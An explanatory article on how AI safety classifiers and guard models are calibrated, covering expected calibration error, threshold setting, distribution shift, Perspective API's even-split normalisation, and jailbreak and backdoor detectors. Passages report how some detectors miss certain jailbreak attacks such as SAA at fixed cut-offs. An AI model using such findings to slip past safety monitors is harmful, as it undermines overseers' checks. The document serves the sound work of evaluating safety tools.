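# Who Chooses the Data That AI Safety Scores Are Calibrated Against

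## What a safety score is calibrated against

A safety classifier is a model that scores how harmful a prompt, reply or image appears to be, usually from 0 to 1. Companies use these classifiers to catch dangerous requests to chatbots and dangerous answers from them, and to sort what users post on online platforms. If a score is above some cut-off, the operator blocks the item, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. To establish what a score means, or to choose the cut-off, somebody has to compare scores with correct labels on a set of examples. This step is called calibration, and its result depends on the examples.

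Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model does not directly output a probability for each label. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to take the model's raw scores for the words it could write next, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescale them to add up to 1. A score of 0.9 for "unsafe" then means that the model gives "unsafe" nine times the weight of "safe", not necessarily that nine in ten such items are harmful. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a variation used by IBM's guard model, which first adds together the weights of all the variants of "yes" and "no" among the most likely next words.

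A security product's score can have a different meaning. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, by Konstantin Berlin at Cisco (2026), defines the score by how rarely harmless items reach it. One harmless item in 1,000 reaches 0.5, one in 100,000 reaches 0.85, and one in a million reaches 0.95. On that scale, about three harmless items in a million reach 0.9, but the score does not estimate how many flagged items are harmful.

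OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service describes each score as the model's "confidence" but doesn't name a population on which that confidence was checked. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older documentation warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide doesn't include that warning, but it says that the underlying model will keep changing and that cut-offs based on the scores may need recalibration.

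### Probabilities and cut-offs

Probability calibration is the property that would justify the natural reading of 0.9. A classifier has it if, among all items with score $s$, the share of harmful ones equals $s$:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) states the condition for yes-or-no outcomes such as reoffending, and adds that it should hold within each group of people separately. Whether a classifier satisfies the formula also depends on the population of inputs and labels that $P$ is taken over, so the same classifier can satisfy it on one population and fail it on another.

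No real classifier satisfies it exactly, so researchers measure the shortfall, most often with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the classifier's verdicts into bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

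Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of verdicts. As an example, a hypothetical guard model has given 100 verdicts. Confidence is the score of the label the model chose, so with two labels it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Three bins of equal width cover that range.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
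| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to 0.105, an ECE of 10.5%. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor. The average can also hide a larger error, because the bottom row pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. If 30 of those 50 verdicts were "safe" and all correct, and 20 were "unsafe" and half of them wrong, then a verdict of "0.95 unsafe" would be right only half the time, and the ECE would still be 10.5%.

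When Liu and colleagues computed the ECE of nine guard models on a dozen public datasets, the choice of dataset mattered as much as the choice of model. Meta's Llama-Guard was better calibrated than WildGuard, another open guard model, on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with an ECE of 9.0% compared with 33.8%. But Llama-Guard was far worse on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with an ECE of 68.1% compared with WildGuard's 6.3%.

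Threshold calibration asks for less than a probability. The operator picks a false-positive budget $\alpha$, the highest share of harmless items it is willing to flag, and then looks for the cut-off that only this share of the harmless calibration examples exceeds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\bigr)$$

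where $C$ is the set of harmless calibration examples and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of their scores. With 200 examples and a budget of 5%, ten of the 200 score above the cut-off. The rule uses no harmful examples at all. Nor do the scores have to be probabilities, since only their order counts.

Small calibration sets make thresholds unreliable. Under Berlin's planning rule, an operator who wants a false-positive rate $p$ to within a relative margin $r$ needs about $4/(r^2p)$ harmless examples. A target of 0.1% with a relative margin of 25% therefore requires about 64,000 examples. Tehabsim and colleagues set some of their 5% thresholds on 200 prompts, and they estimate that chance alone could raise the actual rate to about 9%.

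### Training, calibration and test data

Developers fit the classifier on training data. They then use a separate calibration set to turn raw scores into probabilities or to choose a threshold, and report performance on a test set used in neither step. The threshold is chosen to meet its target on the calibration set, so only the test result is evidence of how it performs on new data. Berlin tried the Cisco method on credit-card fraud, with 85,442 transactions for training, 59,809 for calibration and 139,556 for testing. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the rate was 0.0100% on the calibration set and 0.0093% on the test set, or 13 false alarms among 139,315 legitimate transactions.

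Smaller projects have less data to divide. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) trained its guard for Bangla prompts on 1,664 rows and used a single development set of 348 rows both to calibrate the guard's probabilities and to choose its cut-off of 0.43. It also includes a profile with a cut-off of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. A prompt that scores 0.4 is therefore refused only at the lower cut-off.

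A clean split protects against overfitting but little else. Berlin's three slices all come from one collection of European card transactions, and Guo and colleagues say they assume that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution. The validation distribution is the population, real or constructed, from which the calibration set is drawn. If it differs from what users later send, a test set from the same source will differ in the same way, and the test result will look fine despite the mismatch.

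### Two populations and their mix

A labelled calibration set usually has a harmless part and a harmful part, and somebody chooses each. A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of harmful examples it flags, so each rate depends on only one part of the set.

Tests by Tehabsim and colleagues show how much the harmful half of the data can matter. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. One detector, MTK, reads the internal signals of the model under attack. On Meta's Llama-3, with the cut-off set to allow 5% false positives on real users' prompts, MTK flagged 95.6% of prompts from the AutoDAN attack but only 0.2% from SAA, an attack that adds an adversarial suffix to the request. A developer who tested on AutoDAN alone would report a nearly perfect detector.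 AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, differed much less between the attacks, at 0.984 for AutoDAN and 0.918 for SAA. Some misses of this kind also disappear with a slightly looser cut-off. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA went from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that a cut-off set on safe examples limits the false-positive rate, provided the later safe traffic comes from the same population. It also notes that this control alone does not limit the share of unsafe items that go undetected.

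Medical researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s and call it the spectrum effect. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of a test's sensitivity, or true-positive rate, does not specify which group of people it applies to. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that false alarms vary with the other conditions found in people without the disease, and misses vary with how severe the disease is in those who have it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, work through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study takes its 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and its 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test catches 97% of infections and clears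 97% of the uninfected. Another study samples the general population and gets 72% and 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. The test and the prevalence are the same in both calculations, but the clinic study got better figures because it compared very sick patients with controls who had nothing resembling the disease. A safety benchmark that sets blatant attacks against bland office requests has the same flaw.

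Whoever calibrates a score also chooses the prevalence, the share of harmful items in the population. Changing it leaves both error rates the same but changes the probability that an item with a given score is harmful. Other things equal, if nine in ten items scoring 0.9 are harmful when half the population is harmful, only about one in twelve are when the prevalence is one in a hundred. This is part of Berlin's case for defining scores by false positives alone. Harmless traffic is plentiful and changes slowly compared with attacks, which are scarce and hard to enumerate. The drawback is that an operator reading such a score cannot tell how many of its flags deserve action. The slow change also helps only operators who calibrate on their own harmless traffic rather than on examples borrowed from elsewhere.

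### How the data can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for calibration and the data encountered in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classify shifts by which probability involving the input $x$ or its label $y$ changes.

In an input shift, or covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. People send different things, but any given message is as harmful as before. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's cut-off for a 5% budget on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran it on real users' prompts from a dataset named ToxicChat. The false-positive rate there was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the underlying model. The small size of the Dolly set does not explain the gap, because an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower rate. (Real shifts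 are seldom pure, and this one may not be.)

The detector can still be sound after such a shift. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour. It tracks how often the model accepts words proposed by a draft model that uses less compute. The acceptance rate is high on structured tasks such as mathematics and code, but lower and more variable on summarisation, so a cut-off set on one type of task misclassifies prompts on the other. In all four domains, the rate for triggered prompts was still well below the clean average. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and resetting the cut-off on representative traffic.

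In a prevalence shift, also known as label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not, so harmful items become more or less common but look the same as before. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare in production traffic, meaning what real users send to a deployed system. A test set with enough of these conversations to measure anything has to contain far more than their natural share. OpenAI built its mental health test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Those cases are harder, as well as more common in the test sets than in production, so correcting for prevalence alone would not recover the everyday error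 rate.

Concept shift is a change in what counts as harmful, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes and the same text gets a different label. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 model outputs that counted as harmful by HarmBench's standard and found that only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. An operator who moved from the looser standard to the stricter one would see the same traffic and scores but have to call most of those 40 outputs false alarms.

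An operator's options depend on the kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports experiments on systems that act only when their confidence is high enough. One of its datasets, CLINC, contains requests to an assistant, some of them outside the assistant's scope. When the out-of-scope share rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the true new share brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. When the meaning of the labels shifted and the inputs stayed the same, reweighting could not help because there was no change in the inputs to correct for. Fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 after a 5% shift but roughly halved the share of requests the system acted on, and after a 10% shift the recalibrated system did not act on any. Monitoring was also slow to detect this kind of shift, catching a 2.5% shift only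 11.3% of the time with 2,000 checks.

### The decisions and who makes them

Building a validation distribution comes down to a handful of decisions, and it is easy to make several of them without noticing.

- Where the harmless text comes from. Curated instructions, real users' prompts and harmless prompts that merely look dangerous can each produce a different cut-off.
- Where the attacks come from. Published jailbreaks are easy to collect, but a set of them leaves out attackers who tune their prompts against the detector itself.
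- The mix of harmless and harmful items. It can follow real traffic, be an even split, or simply be whatever the collection happened to yield.
- The languages and scripts. A cut-off chosen on English prompts is an untested guess for Bangla ones.
- Who labels the examples. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and agreed completely on 52. Harm in a prompt is hardly a crisper concept than pneumonia.
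- The date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) carries a date of June 2026 and reports results on datasets available in September 2024.
- The length of the exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, a weakness that no set of single prompts could reveal.
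- The format. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) has separate calibrated thresholds for users' queries and models' responses, and for plain text and text with images.

The date of the calibration data is easy to overlook because a score can keep ranking items well while its predicted rates drift from the actual ones. Van Calster and colleagues describe this happening to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed the drift. They conclude that a check on one population, using one measurement method at one time, describes only that setting at that time.

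Several parties can make these decisions, often for the same classifier. The model developer trains it and may ship it with a built-in flag, as OpenAI does. A benchmark author decides what goes into a public dataset, usually without knowing who will later set a cut-off on it. A business customer can override the developer by setting its own cut-off. The sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for its guardrail software, blocks any message that OpenAI's model scores above 0.5 for violence, and the customer can change that number. An online platform can calibrate on its own users' posts, which outsiders seldom see.

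Regulators and standards bodies can write required refusal rates into rules. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services, in effect since 1 November 2025. According to a summary on the website of Tech Jack Solutions, it requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a service should refuse and another of at least 500 legitimate ones. In samples of 300 from each, the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the legitimate ones. Even with these limits, a service's result depends on which legitimate questions go into the bank.

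For any safety score, there are four things to find out: who chose the examples, what probability or error rate they claimed based on them, how the same classifier performed with the same cut-off on other data, and how much of this they disclosed to the people who rely on the score.

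## Perspective API and toxicity scores set on an even split

Perspective API is a free web service that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem to its readers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. A website sends it text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and can also request scores for attributes such as insults and threats. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service covers 18 languages, and Jigsaw said in a 2021 press release that it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

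Each publisher decides how to use the scores. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes sites that warn people before they post, sort the queue for human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review. The New York Times, which shared 16 million moderated comments with Jigsaw, used the scores to approve comments that would probably pass a manual check. The gaming platform FACEIT used them to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for comment sections that rejects any comment scoring above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting.

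Researchers adopted Perspective as a measuring tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to score language models' output.

### What 0.8 was supposed to mean

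According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a user's question on GitHub, a comment like "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. Researchers have repeated this interpretation for years. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge a tweet toxic, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find a text toxic.

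The reading probably comes from how Jigsaw made its training labels. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six out of ten called toxic was labeled 0.6. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would output a share of people.

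But Jigsaw adjusted the model's raw output before anyone saw it, using isotonic regression. This method finds the step function that best fits a set of labelled examples (in squared error) without going down as the raw score goes up. Suppose the set has 500 comments, sorted by raw score into five groups of 100, and the groups contain 10, 35, 25, 80 and 100 toxic comments. Because the third group has fewer than the second, the method pools the two and gives both their average. The adjusted scores are then 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.80 and 1.00. The comments stay in the same order, apart from ties, but each score now equals the share of comments with that score that are toxic *in this set*.

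In this invented set, 250 of the 500 comments are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a note that Jigsaw published in 2017, report that the real dataset Jigsaw used to normalise its scores was also half toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues understood the main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators as Jigsaw replaced one model with the next, although they add that Jigsaw had not published the full method. A publisher that has built 0.8 into its software doesn't want to retune it after every release, and a fixed reference set is a sensible way to avoid that. An even split also supplies plenty of toxic examples, which a random sample of comments would not.

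The normalisation therefore supports a claim about the share of comments that are toxic, not the documentation's claim about "8 out of 10 people". If ten comments all score 0.8, the documentation's claim implies that eight in ten readers would call each one toxic. Under the normalisation, eight of the ten comments would be toxic, and readers might agree about every one of them. That share is 80% only where half of all comments are toxic.

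Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, cite Jigsaw's note on normalisation and conclude that the score can be read as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues call the same score uncalibrated. Both descriptions can be right, because Jigsaw calibrated the score to an artificial population of comments unlike that of any real comment section.

### Correcting for prevalence

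Bayes' rule shows how much the even split matters. In odds form, for a comment with score $s$ on a platform where a share $\pi$ of comments is toxic,

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid s)}{P(\text{non-toxic} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{toxic})}{P(s \mid \text{non-toxic})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often toxic comments get this score than non-toxic ones do. The second is the odds that a comment is toxic before anyone looks at its score. On an even split the second factor is 1, so if the score is calibrated there, the likelihood ratio must be $s/(1-s)$. Putting that back into the formula gives the odds at any other prevalence:

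$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid s)}{P(\text{non-toxic} \mid s)} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For a score of 0.8, the first factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. If 5% of comments are toxic, the second factor is 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The product is 4 to 19, so the probability that the comment is toxic is 4/23, or about 17%. If 1% of comments are toxic, the odds are 4 to 99 and the probability is about 4%.

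Counting comments gives the same answer. In the invented set of 500, the group that scored 0.8 had 80 toxic comments and 20 non-toxic ones. Keeping the set's 250 toxic comments and multiplying the non-toxic ones by 19 makes the whole set 5% toxic. The group at 0.8 then has 80 toxic comments and 380 non-toxic ones, and 80 out of 460 is 17%.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Half toxic | 10% toxic | 5% toxic | 1% toxic |
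|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 70% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 80% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95% | 68% | 50% | 16% |

In the top row, a score of 0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the comment is exactly as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. On a platform where 5% of comments are toxic, a comment would need a score of about 0.987 to have an 80% chance of being toxic.

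The correction assumes that toxic and non-toxic comments each keep the same spread of scores when the prevalence changes. If Jigsaw built its even set by drawing at random from the toxic and the non-toxic comments of some forum, the assumption holds for that forum, and the formula corrects for the even split. The assumption is much less safe for a different platform. Gehman and colleagues describe the training data as comments from Wikipedia, The New York Times and other news sites. On a gaming forum where friends swear at each other, more of the non-toxic comments would reach 0.8, so the likelihood ratio would be lower than 4 and even the corrected probability would be too high.

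Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain that the assumption suits cases where the label comes first and produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. With toxicity, the words usually come first and readers then judge them, so it can be more reasonable to assume that the share of toxic comments at each score stays the same while the number of comments at each score changes. If so, the prevalence correction would be a mistake.

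The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate. Wu and Resnick simulated a weak classifier on data where the share at each score was fixed and the true prevalence was 33.4%. A method that assumed a fixed spread of scores within each class estimated 98%. In the reverse case, where the spreads were fixed and the true prevalence was 60%, the method that assumed a fixed share at each score estimated 23.9%. Errors were smaller with strong classifiers. In the first situation, a strong one gave an estimate of 63.1% when the true prevalence was 59.7%. For Perspective, the formula is a good guide to how misleading an even split can be, but an operator who needs the actual probability has to label some comments.

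### Labelling a small sample

Vidgen and colleagues did this for British politics. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 general election and scored them with Perspective. They then sampled 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide score interval, and five trained annotators labelled each tweet without seeing its score. If the scores had been probabilities for this population, about half of the sample would have been toxic. The annotators marked between 12 and 103 tweets as toxic.

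Vidgen and colleagues took the majority vote on each tweet and fitted a new curve from score to probability. On that curve, a score of about 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.2. To check the curve, they fitted it on 80% of the labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of that gain comes from lowering scores that were too high. With so few toxic tweets, even guessing 5% for every tweet would have given a Brier score well under 0.25.

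Their recipe is short enough for most research teams to follow:

1. Run the classifier on the data to be analysed.
2. Sample evenly across the range of scores.
3. Have people label the sample using the classifier's original definition.
4. Compare the labels with the scores.
5. Fit a new curve if they disagree.

By 1,000 labels, the curve's precision was improving only slowly. The curve was least precise for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most, so extra labels would help most there. That range includes several popular cut-offs.

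The new curve also lets a researcher estimate the number of toxic tweets without choosing a cut-off score. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received about 3,700 tweets, of which two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so a chart of when the abuse arrived would look quite different depending on the cut-off. The researcher can instead add up the calibrated probabilities. Fifty tweets that each have a 0.2 chance of being toxic should contain about ten toxic ones.

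Wu and Resnick repeated the exercise on comments about news stories on three platforms, with roughly 1,150 labelled comments from each. Perspective's scores were too high across the whole range on all three. Fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. The curves also differed between platforms, and a YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9% of YouTube comments were toxic in 2022, compared with 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. At those rates, the formula above converts a score of 0.8 into a 25% to 37% probability that a comment is toxic.

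Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking, because comments that had the same score before still have the same score afterward. Perspective ranked the British tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.899. Vidgen and colleagues also tested a hate speech classifier with an AUROC of 0.745, and after recalibration none of its scores corresponded to a probability above 0.4. Perspective also does badly when researchers use it to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which human coders had marked political incivility. Perspective's F1 was no higher than 0.33 at any cut-off. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets found.

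### Whose judgement the score predicts

The annotators for the British tweets were university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30, half of them women, and all had at least six weeks' experience of labelling hateful content. The strictest still marked more than eight times as many tweets as the most lenient. The recalibrated score of 0.2 is the chance that most of a panel like this would call the tweet toxic. Wu and Resnick used American crowdworkers, who might have applied a different standard.

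*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a much larger survey, which asked 17,280 participants about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who identify as LGBTQ+, young adults and people who had been harassed themselves were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Tuning the classifier to individual participants improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Toxic comments did not outnumber benign ones in any band of Perspective scores, even the highest. This result overstates the problem for ordinary traffic, because the survey deliberately oversampled comments that people disagreed about. It still raises doubts about interpreting a score as "8 out of 10 people", which doesn't specify which people.

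The instructions given to raters also matter. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the rating scheme let raters apply the label if a comment met either condition. They also found no published account of who the raters were, so an outsider who finds that Perspective scores one group's speech more harshly can't tell whether the raters, the instructions or the choice of text is responsible.

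The best-known errors of this kind involve words for identities. In 2017 Fortune reported that the technology site Engadget had found that the sentence "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87%. A Jigsaw slide deck listed scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam." Jigsaw explained that people often attack these groups online, so the words for them appeared disproportionately in toxic training comments. To correct this, it added 4,620 non-toxic examples from Wikipedia articles to the original 127,820.

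Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the model had done well on its test data and that the team had audited the raters' labels for accuracy. The team learned of the problem only when users found it. A second audit then showed that most training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender had been labeled toxic. Those labels could all have been correct. On those forums, a comment containing the word "gay" was likely to be an insult, so a test set from the same source would have given the model a higher score for associating the word with toxicity.

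Normalisation could not have removed the error either. Isotonic regression uses only the raw score, so it cannot lower the film festival's score without also lowering the score of every insult that got the same raw score. The prevalence correction also fails here, because an arts page has many more harmless sentences about gay people than the forums did, and those sentences score far higher than other harmless text.

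### Cut-offs and silent retraining in research

Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers chose their cut-offs study by study, often without reporting them. Jigsaw did suggest cut-offs, according to a copy of its guidance in *Google*, a help page for the moderation tool ModsysML. It suggested 0.7 or 0.9 to social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 to researchers who filter training data, because lower cut-offs increase the potential for bias. Jigsaw also said that Perspective is not meant for fully automated moderation.

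Gehman and colleagues used a Perspective score of 0.5 as the cut-off for toxicity. Their dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, contains 100,000 sentence openings from the web and is used to test whether a language model will continue them in a toxic way. Perspective scores both the openings and the continuations. As a check, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. Agreement was 80% on 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2, which are closer to what the benchmark grades. Other researchers then adopted the dataset and the cut-off.

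Meanwhile Jigsaw kept retraining the model. It had an announcement list but told users it could not notify them of every update, and they could not request an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending the RealToxicityPrompts texts back to Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. They report that the number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49%, although their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

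They also rescored the model outputs in HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models at the time. Thirteen models got a different toxicity figure, and 24 changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although neither the model nor its outputs had changed. The least toxic models hardly moved. Papers commonly used old scores for the openings and new ones for the continuations, which made models look less toxic than if both had been scored with the same version, old or new.

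Normalising the scores was meant to keep the cut-off stable, and these results suggest that it did not. But the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts are a harsh test of stability. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, and since high scores are rare on the web, the top quarter would have included many harmless sentences that the old model had scored too high. Any new model with different errors would give those sentences lower scores. By 2023 only 5,228 sentences scored 0.75 or more, and some of that fall comes from how the set was chosen.

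Wu and Resnick's data are better evidence because they scored comments week by week without selecting them by score. In May 2022 the scores of many comments suddenly dropped, and so did any estimate of toxicity based on the raw scores. The scoring had probably changed, since people on three platforms are unlikely to have become politer in the same week. The newer scores were still too high, but they were better as probabilities because they were closer to the share of comments that raters called toxic. The drop also meant that publishers with a fixed cut-off flagged fewer comments, and that researchers could no longer directly compare scores with those from earlier years.

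The estimates that stayed most consistent between versions came from Wu and Resnick's own labelled comments. They scored the same sample with both versions and fitted a separate curve to each. Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever a new model is added, and redo all the old results if the scores have changed.

Outsiders know about these problems largely because Jigsaw was unusually open. It published a model card, advice on cut-offs, training data and its own tests for bias, and it ran public competitions to reduce the errors with identity terms. Rieder and Skop describe Perspective as in many ways an exception among the moderation tools of large internet companies, which are rarely open to scrutiny. Hartmann and colleagues, severe critics of Perspective, warn against concluding that it was worse than closed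 competitors, for which no comparable evidence exists. Jigsaw also disclosed the even split, but users remembered its other explanation, that a score of 0.8 meant 8 out of 10 people would find a comment toxic.

Once the service closes, nobody will be able to check an old cut-off by running new text through Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to publish the model versions and the instructions to raters. Detoxify, which they describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions and so inherits Jigsaw's concept of toxicity.

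## Harmful-prompt detectors with thresholds set on public datasets

Jigsaw built a reference set to keep Perspective's scores stable. Academics who develop detectors of harmful prompts seldom build such a set, and mostly use public datasets made for other purposes. XSTest, for example, is meant to expose chatbots that refuse too much, and contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. HarmBench's harmful requests are for testing how well chatbots resist attacks, and the software company Databricks released Dolly's curated instructions for training chatbots. Free, fixed datasets make detectors easy to compare, but none of these is a sample of what users send to any particular service.

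### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that a guard model's calibration can depend heavily on the dataset. Llama-Guard's expected calibration error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset but 68.1% on HarmBench. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 handwritten harmful prompts, to 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4%, which is still poor by the 10% standard. On WildGuardMix, which mixes harmless and harmful prompts, both guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, but too many of those verdicts were wrong to justify that confidence.

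When guards checked a chatbot's replies, their calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the replies. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Meta's Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar, another open model. Meta had trained Llama-Guard on replies from its own models, which may explain the difference. But the samples were small (69 replies from Llama 2 and 45 from Solar), and ECE tends to come out too high on small samples.

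Some of the most extreme figures partly reflect which prompts the dataset contains. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so every "unsafe" verdict on them is correct and every "safe" verdict is wrong. A program that called everything unsafe with full confidence would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A guard whose "safe" verdicts at 0.95 confidence are correct 95% of the time in ordinary traffic would be wrong every time it gave such a verdict on these datasets.

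The effect of contextual calibration, one of the corrections Liu and colleagues tried, depended on the dataset. The method needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard a blank input, treats the answer as the guard's built-in bias, and divides all later scores by it. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every prompt. This reduced WildGuard's expected calibration error from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench and from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where 1,158 of the 1,680 prompts are safe.

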